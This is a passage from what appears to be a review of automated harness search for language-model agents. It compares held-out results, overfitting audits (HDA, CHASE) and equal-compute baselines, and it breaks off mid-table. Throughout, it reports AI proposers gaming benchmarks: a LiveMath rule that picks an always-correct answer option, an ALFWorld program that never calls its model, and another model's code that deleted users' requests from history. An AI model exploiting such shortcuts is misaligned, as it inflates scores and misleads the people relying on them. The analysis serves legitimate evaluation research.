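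With only the gate, the search score rose 8.0 points and the held-out score rose 6.8, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. Adding the agent's reports raised the search score by another 4 points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6. The merging step then brought the held-out score up to its final level. The 2.6-point drop could be noise on 450 tasks, but it would also be expected if richer information about failures helps a proposer overfit, even with a gate.

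The finished harness also ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the search. It scored 8.0 points higher than the starting harness, which again had only a shell, on the 50 search tasks and 3.4 points higher on the others. The second gain is only slightly more than one standard error. All 500 tasks also come from the same 12 Python projects, 231 of them from Django, so a trick that works throughout the benchmark would raise scores on the held-out tasks too.

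### Comparing several searches on held-out tasks

*ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared design searches on five interactive benchmarks, including customer service, web shopping and simulated science experiments. It divided the tasks into training, validation and held-out sets, and gave each search ten rounds with 15 training attempts per round. It then ran the agent with the best validation score on the held-out tasks, so that selecting the highest score did not inflate the final result.

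Their own system, ADIAS, keeps a list of recurring failures. Each entry records the evidence for the failure, the repairs tried and whether the failure has stopped. A failure counts as fixed only after two further rounds without it. The proposer chooses a few entries to work on and may change up to three parts of the harness at a time. On held-out tasks, ADIAS beat the strongest of five rivals by 25.2% on average. The rivals included AHE, Meta-Harness, Hyperagents and a standard handcrafted agent.

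This is good evidence that the method of search affects performance on new tasks. It is weaker evidence about new benchmarks, because the held-out tasks come from the same environments as the training tasks. ADIAS also begins by looking up public information about the type of task, including likely causes of failure, which may help it on well-known benchmarks.

### Evolving one harness on five benchmarks

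A more direct way to discourage fitting to one benchmark is to search on several at once. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) searched on five benchmarks that cover command-line work, software repair, office documents, banking conversations and general assistance. The search started from a 49-line harness, and the same model both solved the tasks and rewrote the harness.

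Each of the five rounds used 12 new tasks from every benchmark, 60 in all, and no task appeared twice, so a rule that fitted only one round's tasks would not help in the next. The system also kept every new version that passed basic checks, without comparing scores, so it never chose a version because of a lucky score. A limit on added code, which fell from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the last, discouraged the proposer from adding many special cases.

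On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks, the average score rose by 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and by 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Few researchers repeat a whole search, but Xu ran this one three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the final averages were 60.7%, 61.0% and 60.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 18 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 7 on SWE-Bench Pro, but hardly changed on the other three benchmarks.

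Xu then tested the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the search. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, almost matching the 71.2 scored by OpenAI's handcrafted Codex. About nine-tenths of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests searching through a large collection of documents, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and 65 tasks ended in an error because long outputs exceeded the model's input limit. The evolved harness shortened long outputs and solved 57 of those 65 tasks.

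On the other four unseen benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. So although Xu's method avoids reusing tasks, most of its gain on new benchmarks came from fixing one basic fault. The DGM's evolved agent likewise gained most where the starting agent had been nearly unusable.

The other two models did worse. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which may be noise, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Luna wrote code that shortened the conversation history by deleting old messages, including users' requests. Its agents then took longer to finish. Luna wrongly classified the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Comparing old and new scores might have stopped this. Xu's search avoids selection inflation because it does not select, but this also means that nothing removes a bad edit.

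In a second stage, Xu continued the search on a sixth benchmark, Claw-Eval, which includes many tasks with images. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10.4 points on Claw-Eval's image tasks but lost 2.7 on average across the original five benchmarks. One new rule made a category of tasks in GAIA2, the general assistance benchmark, impossible to complete. The search replayed some old tasks to prevent such damage, but none came from that category.

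### Regularising the search

In machine learning, regularisation means penalising complexity to keep a model from fitting every chance detail of its training data. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, September 2026) applies this idea to harness search. The proposer may combine three or four edits in an early candidate but only one by the end of the search, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. Before a candidate is scored, a second model reads it and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The system also tells the proposer to delete components that have produced no gain for several rounds.

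Two further rules deal with noise and cost. Before the search, the researchers run the unchanged harness repeatedly to see how far its score moves by chance. The search then refuses any candidate that falls further than this below the best score so far. If a candidate's gain exceeds the chance range, the search limits its extra use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes:

allowed increase in tokens = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × gain in score

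The coding search allowed a candidate to use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional pass. A candidate with seven additional passes could therefore use up to 185% more, and the search accepted one that used 130% more. It would have rejected the same increase for a single additional pass.

Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with Meta-Harness, AHE, TTHE (which changes the harness while the agent is in use) and HarnessX (which assembles the harness from standard modules). All five searches had the same model, starting harness and budget, and searched on 120 legal tasks from the benchmark Harvey LAB. The table gives their gains over the starting harness, in points. The last column averages three other benchmarks of professional work.

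| Search | Search tasks | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

RRSI gained least on the search tasks and most on the other benchmarks. When Xia and colleagues removed all its restrictions, the search gain rose to 3.4 points and the gain on the other benchmarks fell to 0.6. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, which regularisation seems to have prevented. The evidence is not yet firm. On APEX-Agents, one of the three other benchmarks, the gain of 3.7 points comes from one attempt at each of 480 tasks and has a standard error of about 3.1. The small losses of AHE and TTHE may also be noise. The RRSI harness used 55% more tokens than the starting harness, so some of its gain may come from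 extra computation.

A language model graded much of this work, so the search might have produced a harness that writes in a style such a grader scores highly. Xia and colleagues therefore repeated the search on engineering design tasks, which simulators grade. RRSI gained 4.9 points on the search benchmark and 4.3 on a different one, although the two use different scoring scales. Less of the gain carried over in coding, where 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 became 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. In a separate coding search with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 14.1 points became 2.2. Both of the smaller gains would be within one standard error if they came from single runs on 500 tasks. RRSI has narrowed the gap convincingly in office work and engineering, but not in coding, where most harness searches take place.

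On the 40 held-out legal tasks from Harvey LAB, all five searches look about equally good, with gains of 1.6 to 2.3 points. The differences between them show up only on the other benchmarks, which matters for how researchers should test premise 2.

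## Shortcuts that held-out tasks do not reveal

Held-out tasks reveal when a harness fits only its search set, but not when it exploits a feature of the whole benchmark, because the held-out tasks share that feature. Either fault would make premise 2 false, but most researchers only run tests that detect the first.

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A harness with a task-specific shortcut might recognise a question by its identifier and open the document that holds the answer. Their example of a benchmark-wide shortcut comes from OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about 697 US Treasury bulletins. Over half the questions mention a scale such as millions, and 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A harness could therefore include an instruction to look for the unit just above the table.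 This would also help on held-out OfficeQA questions, but it might fail on documents with a different layout.

A shortcut that works across a whole benchmark raises the gains on both the search set and the held-out tasks, so the two gains can match even if the changes to the harness don't help outside that benchmark.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues designed Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA) to find out where a gain comes from. It adds two further harnesses to the comparison. One is the starting harness with as much computation per task as the searched harness uses. If the searched harness calls the model ten times as often, for instance, the starting harness might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote. The other is the searched harness with every detected shortcut disabled and everything else left alone. If *S* is the score on the search set, the three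 parts of the gain are:

*O* = *S*(searched harness) − *S*(searched harness with shortcuts disabled)

*T* = *S*(starting harness with equal computation) − *S*(starting harness)

*G* = *S*(searched harness with shortcuts disabled) − *S*(starting harness with equal computation)

The whole gain is the sum of *O*, which measures overfitting, *T*, which measures test-time scaling, and *G*, which is the rest. Any shortcut the audit misses stays in *G*, so Ding and colleagues treat *O* as a lower bound on overfitting and *G* as an upper bound on improvement that could generalise.

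An AI agent audits the harness by reading its code, prompts and logs. It looks for direct shortcuts, such as constant answers, lookup tables and code that bypasses the model. It also looks for rules that depend on how the benchmark's makers built the tasks, such as thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics. A human reviewer then checks which mechanisms the agent proposes to disable and how it has matched the computation.

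One SWE-bench result shows how these shares are calculated. Meta-Harness raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 27.1 points, or 13 of the 48 search tasks. The new harness warned the model whenever an editing command had changed no file, which would be useful on any project. It also warned when a patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful fixes in the search set were short. A correct fix elsewhere could easily be longer. Disabling the patch-size rule lowered the score by 3 tasks, so *O* is 3/13, or 23%. The new harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls. To match this, Ding and colleagues gave the starting harness three attempts per task instead of two, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The extra attempt gained 3 tasks, so *T* is also 23%. The remaining 7 tasks give a *G* of 54%.

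Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and model. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain on the search set, *O* averaged 54%, *T* 14% and *G* the remaining 32%. The table gives the averages for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Combinations | *O* | *T* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
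| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 results. Giving each benchmark equal weight lowers *O* to about 44%. On CREATE, which rewards a larger pool of good answers, most of the gain came from extra computation. On SWE-bench, the audit found hardly any overfitting. The results show that these searches tend to find an easy shortcut when the benchmark contains one, not that half of any harness's gain is overfitting.

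### The answer option that was always correct

LiveMath has the clearest shortcut. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one answer option is "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven". That option is correct all 21 times.

All three search methods that Ding and colleagues tested found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that checks for the sentence and, if it is there, returns that option without calling the model. AHE added a rule about the option to the model's standing instructions. The third method, from *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), edits only a skill, a short document of advice that the model reads before each task. It wrote advice to treat the option as the default answer.

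The shortcut also works on the held-out questions. The option appears in 53 of the 124 and is correct every time. With the Meta-Harness design, Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. If each question has five options, random guessing would get about 20% right.

A program that chose the always-correct option whenever it appeared and otherwise guessed among five would score about 54% on the held-out questions without doing any mathematics. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 37.6% without a skill and 66.9% with the one that SkillOpt wrote. They fairly describe the learned skills as procedures rather than notes on particular questions, but the rule about the always-correct option would fit that description equally well.

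It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's gain comes from that rule, but the rule also appears in other work. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) prints a skill from a GPT-5.5 run that describes the option as the usual correct choice in many questions. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) tested skills from another method, Trace2Skill, and found that they raised one Qwen model's LiveMath score from about 35% to between 53% and 58%. The skills helped on some subgroups of questions and hurt on others, and the paper attributes the benefit to a narrow rule for choosing answers rather than to better mathematics.

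### The household agent that never called its model

In ALFWorld, an agent reads descriptions of rooms and chooses actions to complete a chore, such as heating some food and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness searched for a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its score on the 50 games used in the search rose from 0% to 100%. The final program never calls the model. It identifies the object and the destination by matching the task's wording against fixed patterns, uses a table of 47 objects to decide where to search, and follows a recipe for each kind of chore. HDA attributes the whole gain to overfitting.

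The program's results on held-out games showed no sign of a problem. It solved 93.3% of 120 new games, most of which Ding and colleagues had deliberately made unfamiliar. Twenty took place in bedrooms, which the search games never used, and 75 involved chores that the search games did not include. The other 25 were of the same kinds as the search games.

One of those chores was cooling an object. The search games had no cooling tasks, but the program includes instructions for cooling things in the fridge. These instructions most likely came from the proposer's prior knowledge of ALFWorld, which has been a public benchmark since 2021. Ding and colleagues give the same explanation. If this is right, no held-out ALFWorld games would be really new to the proposer.

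### Overfitting or ordinary knowledge?

It's less clear that all of this is overfitting. The program's table lists the fridge, countertop and dining table as places to look for a tomato, and these would be sensible places to try in most real kitchens. Heating things in a microwave also works outside ALFWorld.

Other researchers have presented similar results as successes. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash write complete programs to play 16 one-player text games. The programs made no model calls during play and earned a higher average reward than Gemini-2.5-Pro or GPT-5.2-High, at lower cost. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), a search gave a 7-billion-parameter model recipes for ALFWorld chores and advice such as never repeating an action that had no effect. The paper counts the improvement as real because the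 advice addresses mistakes the model was making.

Zhu and colleagues suggest treating a gain as legitimate if it relies on information that the task requires, and as a shortcut if it relies on a feature of the presentation that could change while the task stayed the same. By this standard, using the microwave to heat food is legitimate, because that is how the simulator works. Matching the exact wording of the instructions is a shortcut, because rephrasing them could make the program fail without changing the task.

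The table of locations is harder to classify. It would be less useful if someone moved the objects, even though every chore would still be possible, but a sensible person would also look for the tomato in the fridge first. Whether the table is overfitting depends on what its makers claim for it. It is ordinary domain knowledge if they present it only as part of a program for playing ALFWorld. But the claim about searched designs is that the search has found a better way to build agents around a language model. The program is very weak evidence for that claim because it doesn't use the language model, so Ding and colleagues are right not to count this gain towards it, even if "overfitting" is a harsh word for some of what the program contains.

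### Choosing by validation score

Ding and colleagues also tested how well a validation set guards against overfitting, using Meta-Harness in 16 combinations of model and benchmark. They showed the proposer only the total validation score, so it could not study the validation tasks. They then used held-out tasks to compare the harness with the best validation score to the one with the best search score.

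Choosing by validation score gave a better held-out result in 10 cases and a worse one in 6. If the two ways of choosing were equally good, a split at least this favourable to validation would happen by chance about 23% of the time. The average changes are more encouraging on ALFWorld and SWE-bench, where scores rose by 8.0 and 8.5 points, but scores rose by only 0.8 points on LiveMath and fell slightly on CREATE. In 14 of the 16 cases, the held-out gain was still smaller than the gain measured on the ordinary search's own search set.

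Part of the trouble is that small validation sets give noisy scores. The validation sets had 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 tasks for SWE-bench. If a harness solves half of such tasks, its score has a standard error of about 12 points on the first set and 10 on the second. *WikiSkill* (2026), which uses the same 18 LiveMath questions to decide whether to accept edits, acknowledges that validation sets this small can make those decisions noisy. Wang and colleagues chose their harness with only 10 validation tasks and found no significant held-out gain on Terminal-Bench.

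More validation tasks would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't reveal a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark. LiveMath's validation questions contain the same always-correct option, so a harness that exploits it also gets a better validation score. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it improves the validation score, and its rule about the option passed that check.

Some newer systems add checks beyond the benchmark's own tasks. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) selects by validation score, then runs the final harness unchanged on datasets from different sources. *TransHarness* (2026) adds a separate review of the reasoning behind each edit and withholds the edit's test statistics from that review, so that a badly reasoned edit can't pass because it scored well.

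### How far to trust the attribution

HDA's figures depend on what the auditor calls a shortcut. All of AHE's 48.6-point gain on LiveMath with Claude Opus 4.8 counts as overfitting, for example. Ding and colleagues say AHE's rule tells the model to choose a particular answer option without solving the problem. But the excerpt they print tells the model to choose that option if some true statement is stronger than the best concrete option, which is what the option means. A careful teacher might give the same advice. The human review guards against blunders by the AI auditor, but another reviewer could reasonably have classified this rule differently.

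The choice of models also matters. Ten of the 21 significant results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved none of the ALFWorld search games with its starting harness, so a proposer trying to raise the score had good reason to write a program that didn't use the model. A stronger model might give the proposer more ability to build on. Size alone doesn't prevent shortcuts, though, since the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model has an *O* of 95% on ALFWorld, and the AHE result on LiveMath used Opus 4.8.

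The SWE-bench results show that held-out tasks can also reveal problems that the audit does not. With Meta-Harness, Qwen3.6-27B gained 8.3 points on the search set and Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 12.5. The audit found no shortcut and no effect of extra computation, so *G* was 100% in both cases. Yet both harnesses did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

Selection inflation could explain this, since the gains are only 4 and 6 tasks out of 48. HDA has no separate term for luck. When the auditor finds nothing to disable, any luck in the winning score is counted in *G*. When it disables something and reruns the harness, some of the luck may disappear, and HDA counts that drop as overfitting. *O* is therefore not a strict lower bound, at least for harnesses whose scores vary from run to run.

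The percentages also depend on how overlapping gains are divided. A shortcut and extra computation can each be enough to solve the same task, so *O* and *T* can add up to more than the whole gain. When they do, Ding and colleagues credit *O* first and give *T* only what is left, which makes overfitting look larger relative to test-time scaling.

The findings about LiveMath and ALFWorld still hold, because anyone can check them by counting how often one option is correct or seeing that a program makes no model calls. The exact shares for other harnesses are much less certain. Held-out results, which do not depend on the audit, also suggest overfitting. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in 8.

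### Changing the format while keeping the tasks

HDA can disable only the shortcuts that an auditor recognises. Zhu and colleagues try to find the others by experiment. Their method, CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution), adds a second AI agent, the Challenger, which tries to make the proposer's gains disappear. The Challenger can change only how the benchmark presents its tasks, for example through file names, the order of search results or the format of a tool's output. It can't change the harness, the questions or the answers.

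A new format may make the tasks harder for every harness, so CHASE measures the change in the gain rather than the change in the score:

lost gain = (searched − starting, original format) − (searched − starting, new format)

If both harnesses drop by ten points, the lost gain is zero. A positive value means the searched harness depends on the old format more than the starting harness does.

In each round on OfficeQA, the Challenger proposes eight format changes. A program rejects any that fail one of seven checks, such as whether the answers, the available information and the scoring are still the same. CHASE tries two of the remaining changes on one set of tasks and retests the more damaging one on fresh tasks. If that change still removes enough of the gain, CHASE adds the new format to an archive. From then on, the proposer may keep a new harness only if it loses no more than five points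 of gain under any archived format. The final harness is the one with the highest ordinary score among those that meet this condition.

Zhu and colleagues first tested CHASE on Syn-Ledger, a benchmark they built with known shortcuts. Each of its 320 tasks requires computing a sum from two of twelve ledger documents. Five features, including short file names and high search rank, tend to mark the two relevant documents. In a second version of the benchmark, these features don't help identify the relevant documents. HarnessEvolve, the method compared with CHASE in the table, screens its edits for signs of leaked tasks and uses validation tasks to choose the final harness.

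| Harness | Original Syn-Ledger | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.89% | 15.22% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% |

On the original version of the held-out tasks, HarnessEvolve beats CHASE by more than six points. Without the shortcuts, CHASE scores about twice as high as HarnessEvolve, so an ordinary held-out test would have led to choosing the wrong harness. With 208 tasks and three runs of each, neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

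The starting harness also collapses without the shortcuts, although no search had tuned it, so benchmark-wide patterns can evidently help an agent that nobody has fitted to them. The second version is also harder in its own right, since the agent may make only six file-opening calls for twelve documents. Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, so Syn-Ledger shows that CHASE can handle strong shortcuts but not how common shortcuts are in real benchmarks.

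### What CHASE found on real benchmarks

On OfficeQA, the first harness scored 8.16 points above the starting harness on the tasks used for the search. The Challenger's hypothesis was that this harness relied on units and notes being in their usual places around tables. CHASE tested a simpler format change, which kept the text in its original order but moved it to a differently named field in the search results. With that change, the harness scored 5.10 points below the starting harness.

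This shows that the harness was brittle, but it doesn't confirm the Challenger's suspicion. Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well, and the harness's average score did not change. They say that a lost gain shows sensitivity to format, and that calling it a shortcut also requires judging what the software will guarantee in real use. If a tool always returns its text in the same field, a harness may reasonably depend on that.

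Making the harness robust also left little improvement in its scores. The final CHASE harness scored 68.86% on 76 held-out OfficeQA questions, compared with 67.98% for the starting harness and 69.30% for HarnessEvolve. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, CHASE scored 78.22% and the starting harness 76.89%. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero.

The results look better on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The new format there put tags around the issue description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. HarnessEvolve's gain over the starting harness fell from 8.57 points to 3.81, while CHASE's fell only from 11.43 to 10.48.

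However, the test had only 21 tasks, and HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.8 points equals one task. Over five runs per task, or 105 runs in total, its advantage over the starting harness shrank from nine successful runs to four, while CHASE's shrank from twelve to eleven. CHASE also had this format in its archive during its search, whereas HarnessEvolve's search did not include it. The confidence intervals for the difference between the two harnesses include zero.

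The search shows how noisy results on such small sets are. When CHASE tried this format on an earlier version of its harness, that version's lead over the starting harness grew by 16 points on the first ten tasks but fell by 16 points on the ten tasks used for confirmation. CHASE archived the format as damaging, but the two results cancel out, so it isn't clear that the format had any real effect on that harness.

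Zhu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose that one of the archived formats removes every benchmark-wide shortcut. Then, with 97.5% probability, the gain that would survive without shortcuts is at least the smallest gain measured across the archive, minus a margin of

√(2 ln(80*m*)/*n*)

where *m* is the number of formats, including the original, and *n* is the number of held-out tasks. With two formats and 21 tasks, the margin is about 70 points, so the guarantee says nothing useful about a gain of 10. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 4,060 tasks.

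## Does the search beat spending the same computation on a simpler design?

A harness that calls the model ten times per task will often beat one that calls it once, regardless of their other differences. Premise 3 is about how much of a searched design's lead remains when the simpler design gets the same number of calls.

### Two ways to spend more on a task

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes two forms of test-time scaling. In the parallel form, the agent attempts the task several times independently, and a vote, a judge or a test picks one of the results. In the sequential form, the agent keeps revising its work, or starts again after reading its previous attempt.

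Taking a majority vote over repeated answers, or retrying until a test is passed, can raise a score without any new idea in the design. A model that gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time will be right 68% of the time if it answers five times independently and takes the majority. The gain is larger when a test can check whether a result is correct. An agent that solves a task in 40% of its attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

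A search that rewards only the score is likely to find tricks such as repeating an attempt. The best DGM agent makes several attempts and has a model choose among them. Zhang and colleagues report that the higher-scoring agents cost more per task than the original, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Ding and colleagues attributed 14% of the average search gain to extra computation. That part of the gain is useful to anyone willing to pay for it, but a programmer could spend a few minutes writing a loop that repeats attempts, so it is weak evidence that search finds better designs.

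### An equal budget on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues made the comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision with fixes to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from AHE's one-tool harness and had a budget of five attempts per task.

- Parallel sampling made five independent attempts with the starting harness.
- Sequential refinement also kept the starting harness, but the agent read a summary of its last attempt before each new one.
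- Harness evolution, for which they used AHE, attempted every task once per round and rewrote the shared harness between rounds.
- Harness scaling rewrote the harness between attempts at a single task, so each task ended up with its own version.

In one condition, no method had access to the benchmark's tests, so parallel sampling submitted the attempt that the agent judged best, and the other methods used their latest attempt or harness. In the other condition, the methods saw the test results and could use them to choose. The table gives averages over the three models and two runs.

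| Method | Pass rate without tests | Pass rate with tests | Solved at least once in five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution (AHE) | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without the tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone, while parallel sampling gained 4.1 points. Even with the lowest chance variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 2 points. The small loss could therefore easily be chance, but the gain from parallel sampling is probably real. Removing the tests puts AHE at a disadvantage because it uses test results to decide which edits to undo.

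With access to the tests, parallel sampling reached 82.0% and harness evolution 69.7%, but these figures measure different things. Parallel sampling submits whichever of its five attempts passes, while harness evolution uses the tests to choose a harness and then makes one attempt with it.

The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed. AHE, which revised the harness between attempts, solved 79.0% of tasks, while five attempts with an unchanged harness solved 82.0%. The whole gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% with AHE and 74.1% with the unchanged harness. The two larger models each did about equally well with either method.

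The search still did worse than parallel sampling after the budget was doubled. With Opus 4.6, ten attempts per task and access to the tests, the evolved harness passed 73.6% of tasks and parallel sampling passed 88.7%.

Wang and colleagues also read the edits. Most were sensible, such as reminders to produce output before time ran out, but many recorded the fix for one task. In harness scaling, for example, one edit added facts about a token-counting task's dataset to the prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that a competent agent could usually rediscover such information in a single attempt, so recording it saved time without solving the hard tasks.

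They suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may not depend much on the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that these models can solve. The wide range of scores that Lee and colleagues collected for handcrafted agents on Opus 4.6 is evidence against this. But the one-tool harness scored 69.9% with that model, in the upper part of that range, so a search starting there had less room to improve than the range suggests.

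### A majority vote against three searches

Gideoni and colleagues reached a similar result when they compared three searches on AIME: ADAS, a more elaborate evolutionary search called ShinkaEvolve, and a baseline that asked a model for 50 independent designs and kept the best. Every design these searches found did worse on the test questions than a handmade majority vote. Ten further runs showed no clear difference between the ShinkaEvolve design and the baseline's. With more careful measurement, the baseline found a design that only matched a handmade vote over ten answers.

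The same comparison applies to the search itself, which can spend its budget on independent designs instead of building on earlier ones. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the ADAS experiments but varied which earlier designs the proposer was given. When it was given all of them, as in ADAS, the winning designs averaged 52.2 on held-out questions from four benchmarks. They averaged 55.9 when it was given only the seven original handmade designs, so that each new design was independent of the others, and 55.2 when it was given the best seven designs so far.

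All three versions of the search beat the best handmade design, which averaged 49.0. But reading all the earlier results, which is supposed to make a search more than repeated guessing, seems to have made the results worse. These averages cover only three runs, and scores on individual benchmarks varied by several points between runs.

### Choosing an attempt without the answers

The 82.0% for parallel sampling depends on tests that people rarely have in ordinary use. Someone who asks an agent to recover a damaged database has no hidden test to check the result. Programmers often have some tests, but seldom a full set for a feature that doesn't exist yet. When the agent had to choose among five attempts itself, it scored 72.3%, gaining only about 4 of the 14 points available with the tests.

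Other work has found the same weakness in choosing among attempts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt kept rising as agents made more attempts, but the agents could not reliably tell which attempt was correct. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, sometimes rejected a correct attempt even when it had only one to assess. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* examines 36 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks on which some of five runs passed and others failed. A model gave these runs similar scores, with a median gap of 0.049 and gaps below 0.02 on 14 tasks.

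Judging may improve. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that judges choose better among long agent runs when they use a finer scale, score each run several times and assess separate criteria. For now, a fair comparison for everyday use is between the evolved harness, which scored 69.7% with one attempt per task, and parallel sampling without tests, which scored 72.3% with five. The 2.6-point difference is close to the noise level, and the evolved harness uses much less computation if its attempts are about as long. But it had an advantage, because it was scored on the tasks used to evolve it.

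### A design that people can reuse

A search uses its extra attempts once, while parallel sampling makes extra attempts on every new task. Five rounds of search on 89 tasks use 445 attempts. If the resulting harness did as well with one attempt as five plain attempts, it would save four attempts per new task and make up for the search after about 111 tasks. This is the best argument for searching, but it holds only if the harness works as well on new tasks as it did on the old ones.

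Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 held-out tasks. The average held-out score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues' test could have missed a true gain of 5 or 6 points, because with 34 tasks run twice on three models, chance variation between runs alone gives the average gain a standard error of about 3 points. In the HarnessCompass experiments, AHE gained 3.1 points on held-out SWE-bench tasks, and Wang and colleagues' test could not have distinguished a gain of that size from zero.

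Wang and colleagues also switched off one component of AHE, the explore agent. They say it fetches harnesses tuned for the benchmark from outside sources, so including it would mix looking up a solution with learning from feedback. But Lin and colleagues describe an agent that runs once, during the first round, and writes a few reusable skills based on the framework's own code and public material about coding agents. Later rounds may change or delete those skills. Leaving this agent out makes sense for an experiment about feedback, but it means the experiment did not test AHE as published. The published version also ran for ten rounds and made at least two attempts per task in each round, where Wang and colleagues made one.

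Lin and colleagues' evidence for reuse is mixed. Their finished harness raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same 89 tasks that had guided the search. On SWE-bench Verified, which had no part in the search, it solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, a difference of two tasks in 500. It also used 12% fewer tokens, which makes it worth having even if it solves no more tasks.

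The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *TransHarness* (November 2026), which describes a search that compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes rules for when to interrupt the agent and what it should then check. The researchers ran the search on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, then froze each harness and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. The evolved harness scored higher in all twelve comparisons, which covered three models and both simple and well-developed starting harnesses. The gains averaged about 3 points on Terminal-Bench and 4 on DeepSWE.

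Each result is uncertain on its own, and the 95% intervals for the two highest-scoring configurations include zero (−2.4 to 8.8 points and −1.1 to 12.4). But all twelve results were gains, which would be unlikely if the changes had no effect. Results also depend on the method. In the same transfer test on DeepSWE, Meta-Harness lost 4.1 points and RRSI gained only 0.3.

Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, and this small number may also help explain their null result. With 25 or 50 source tasks, the TransHarness method produced harnesses that scored 2 to 3 points below the starting harness on DeepSWE. It produced a gain only with 75 or more.

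The TransHarness experiments gave both harnesses the same execution limits but did not give the starting harness extra attempts. They are good evidence that a search can help on new tasks, but they do not show whether the same computation would have helped as much without a search. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is becoming too easy to test this. GPT-6 Astra scores 89.9% on it with a simple handcrafted harness, and the best TransHarness result is 95.5%, which leaves about four tasks unsolved.

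### Rewriting the harness during play

Wang and colleagues also found that changing the harness clearly helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the agent needed and squaring the result, with a cap slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%.

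This experiment used harness scaling, starting from a plain version of VISTA, a strong handcrafted harness for visual games. The agent could change its harness at any point while playing, with up to 2,000 actions per game. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
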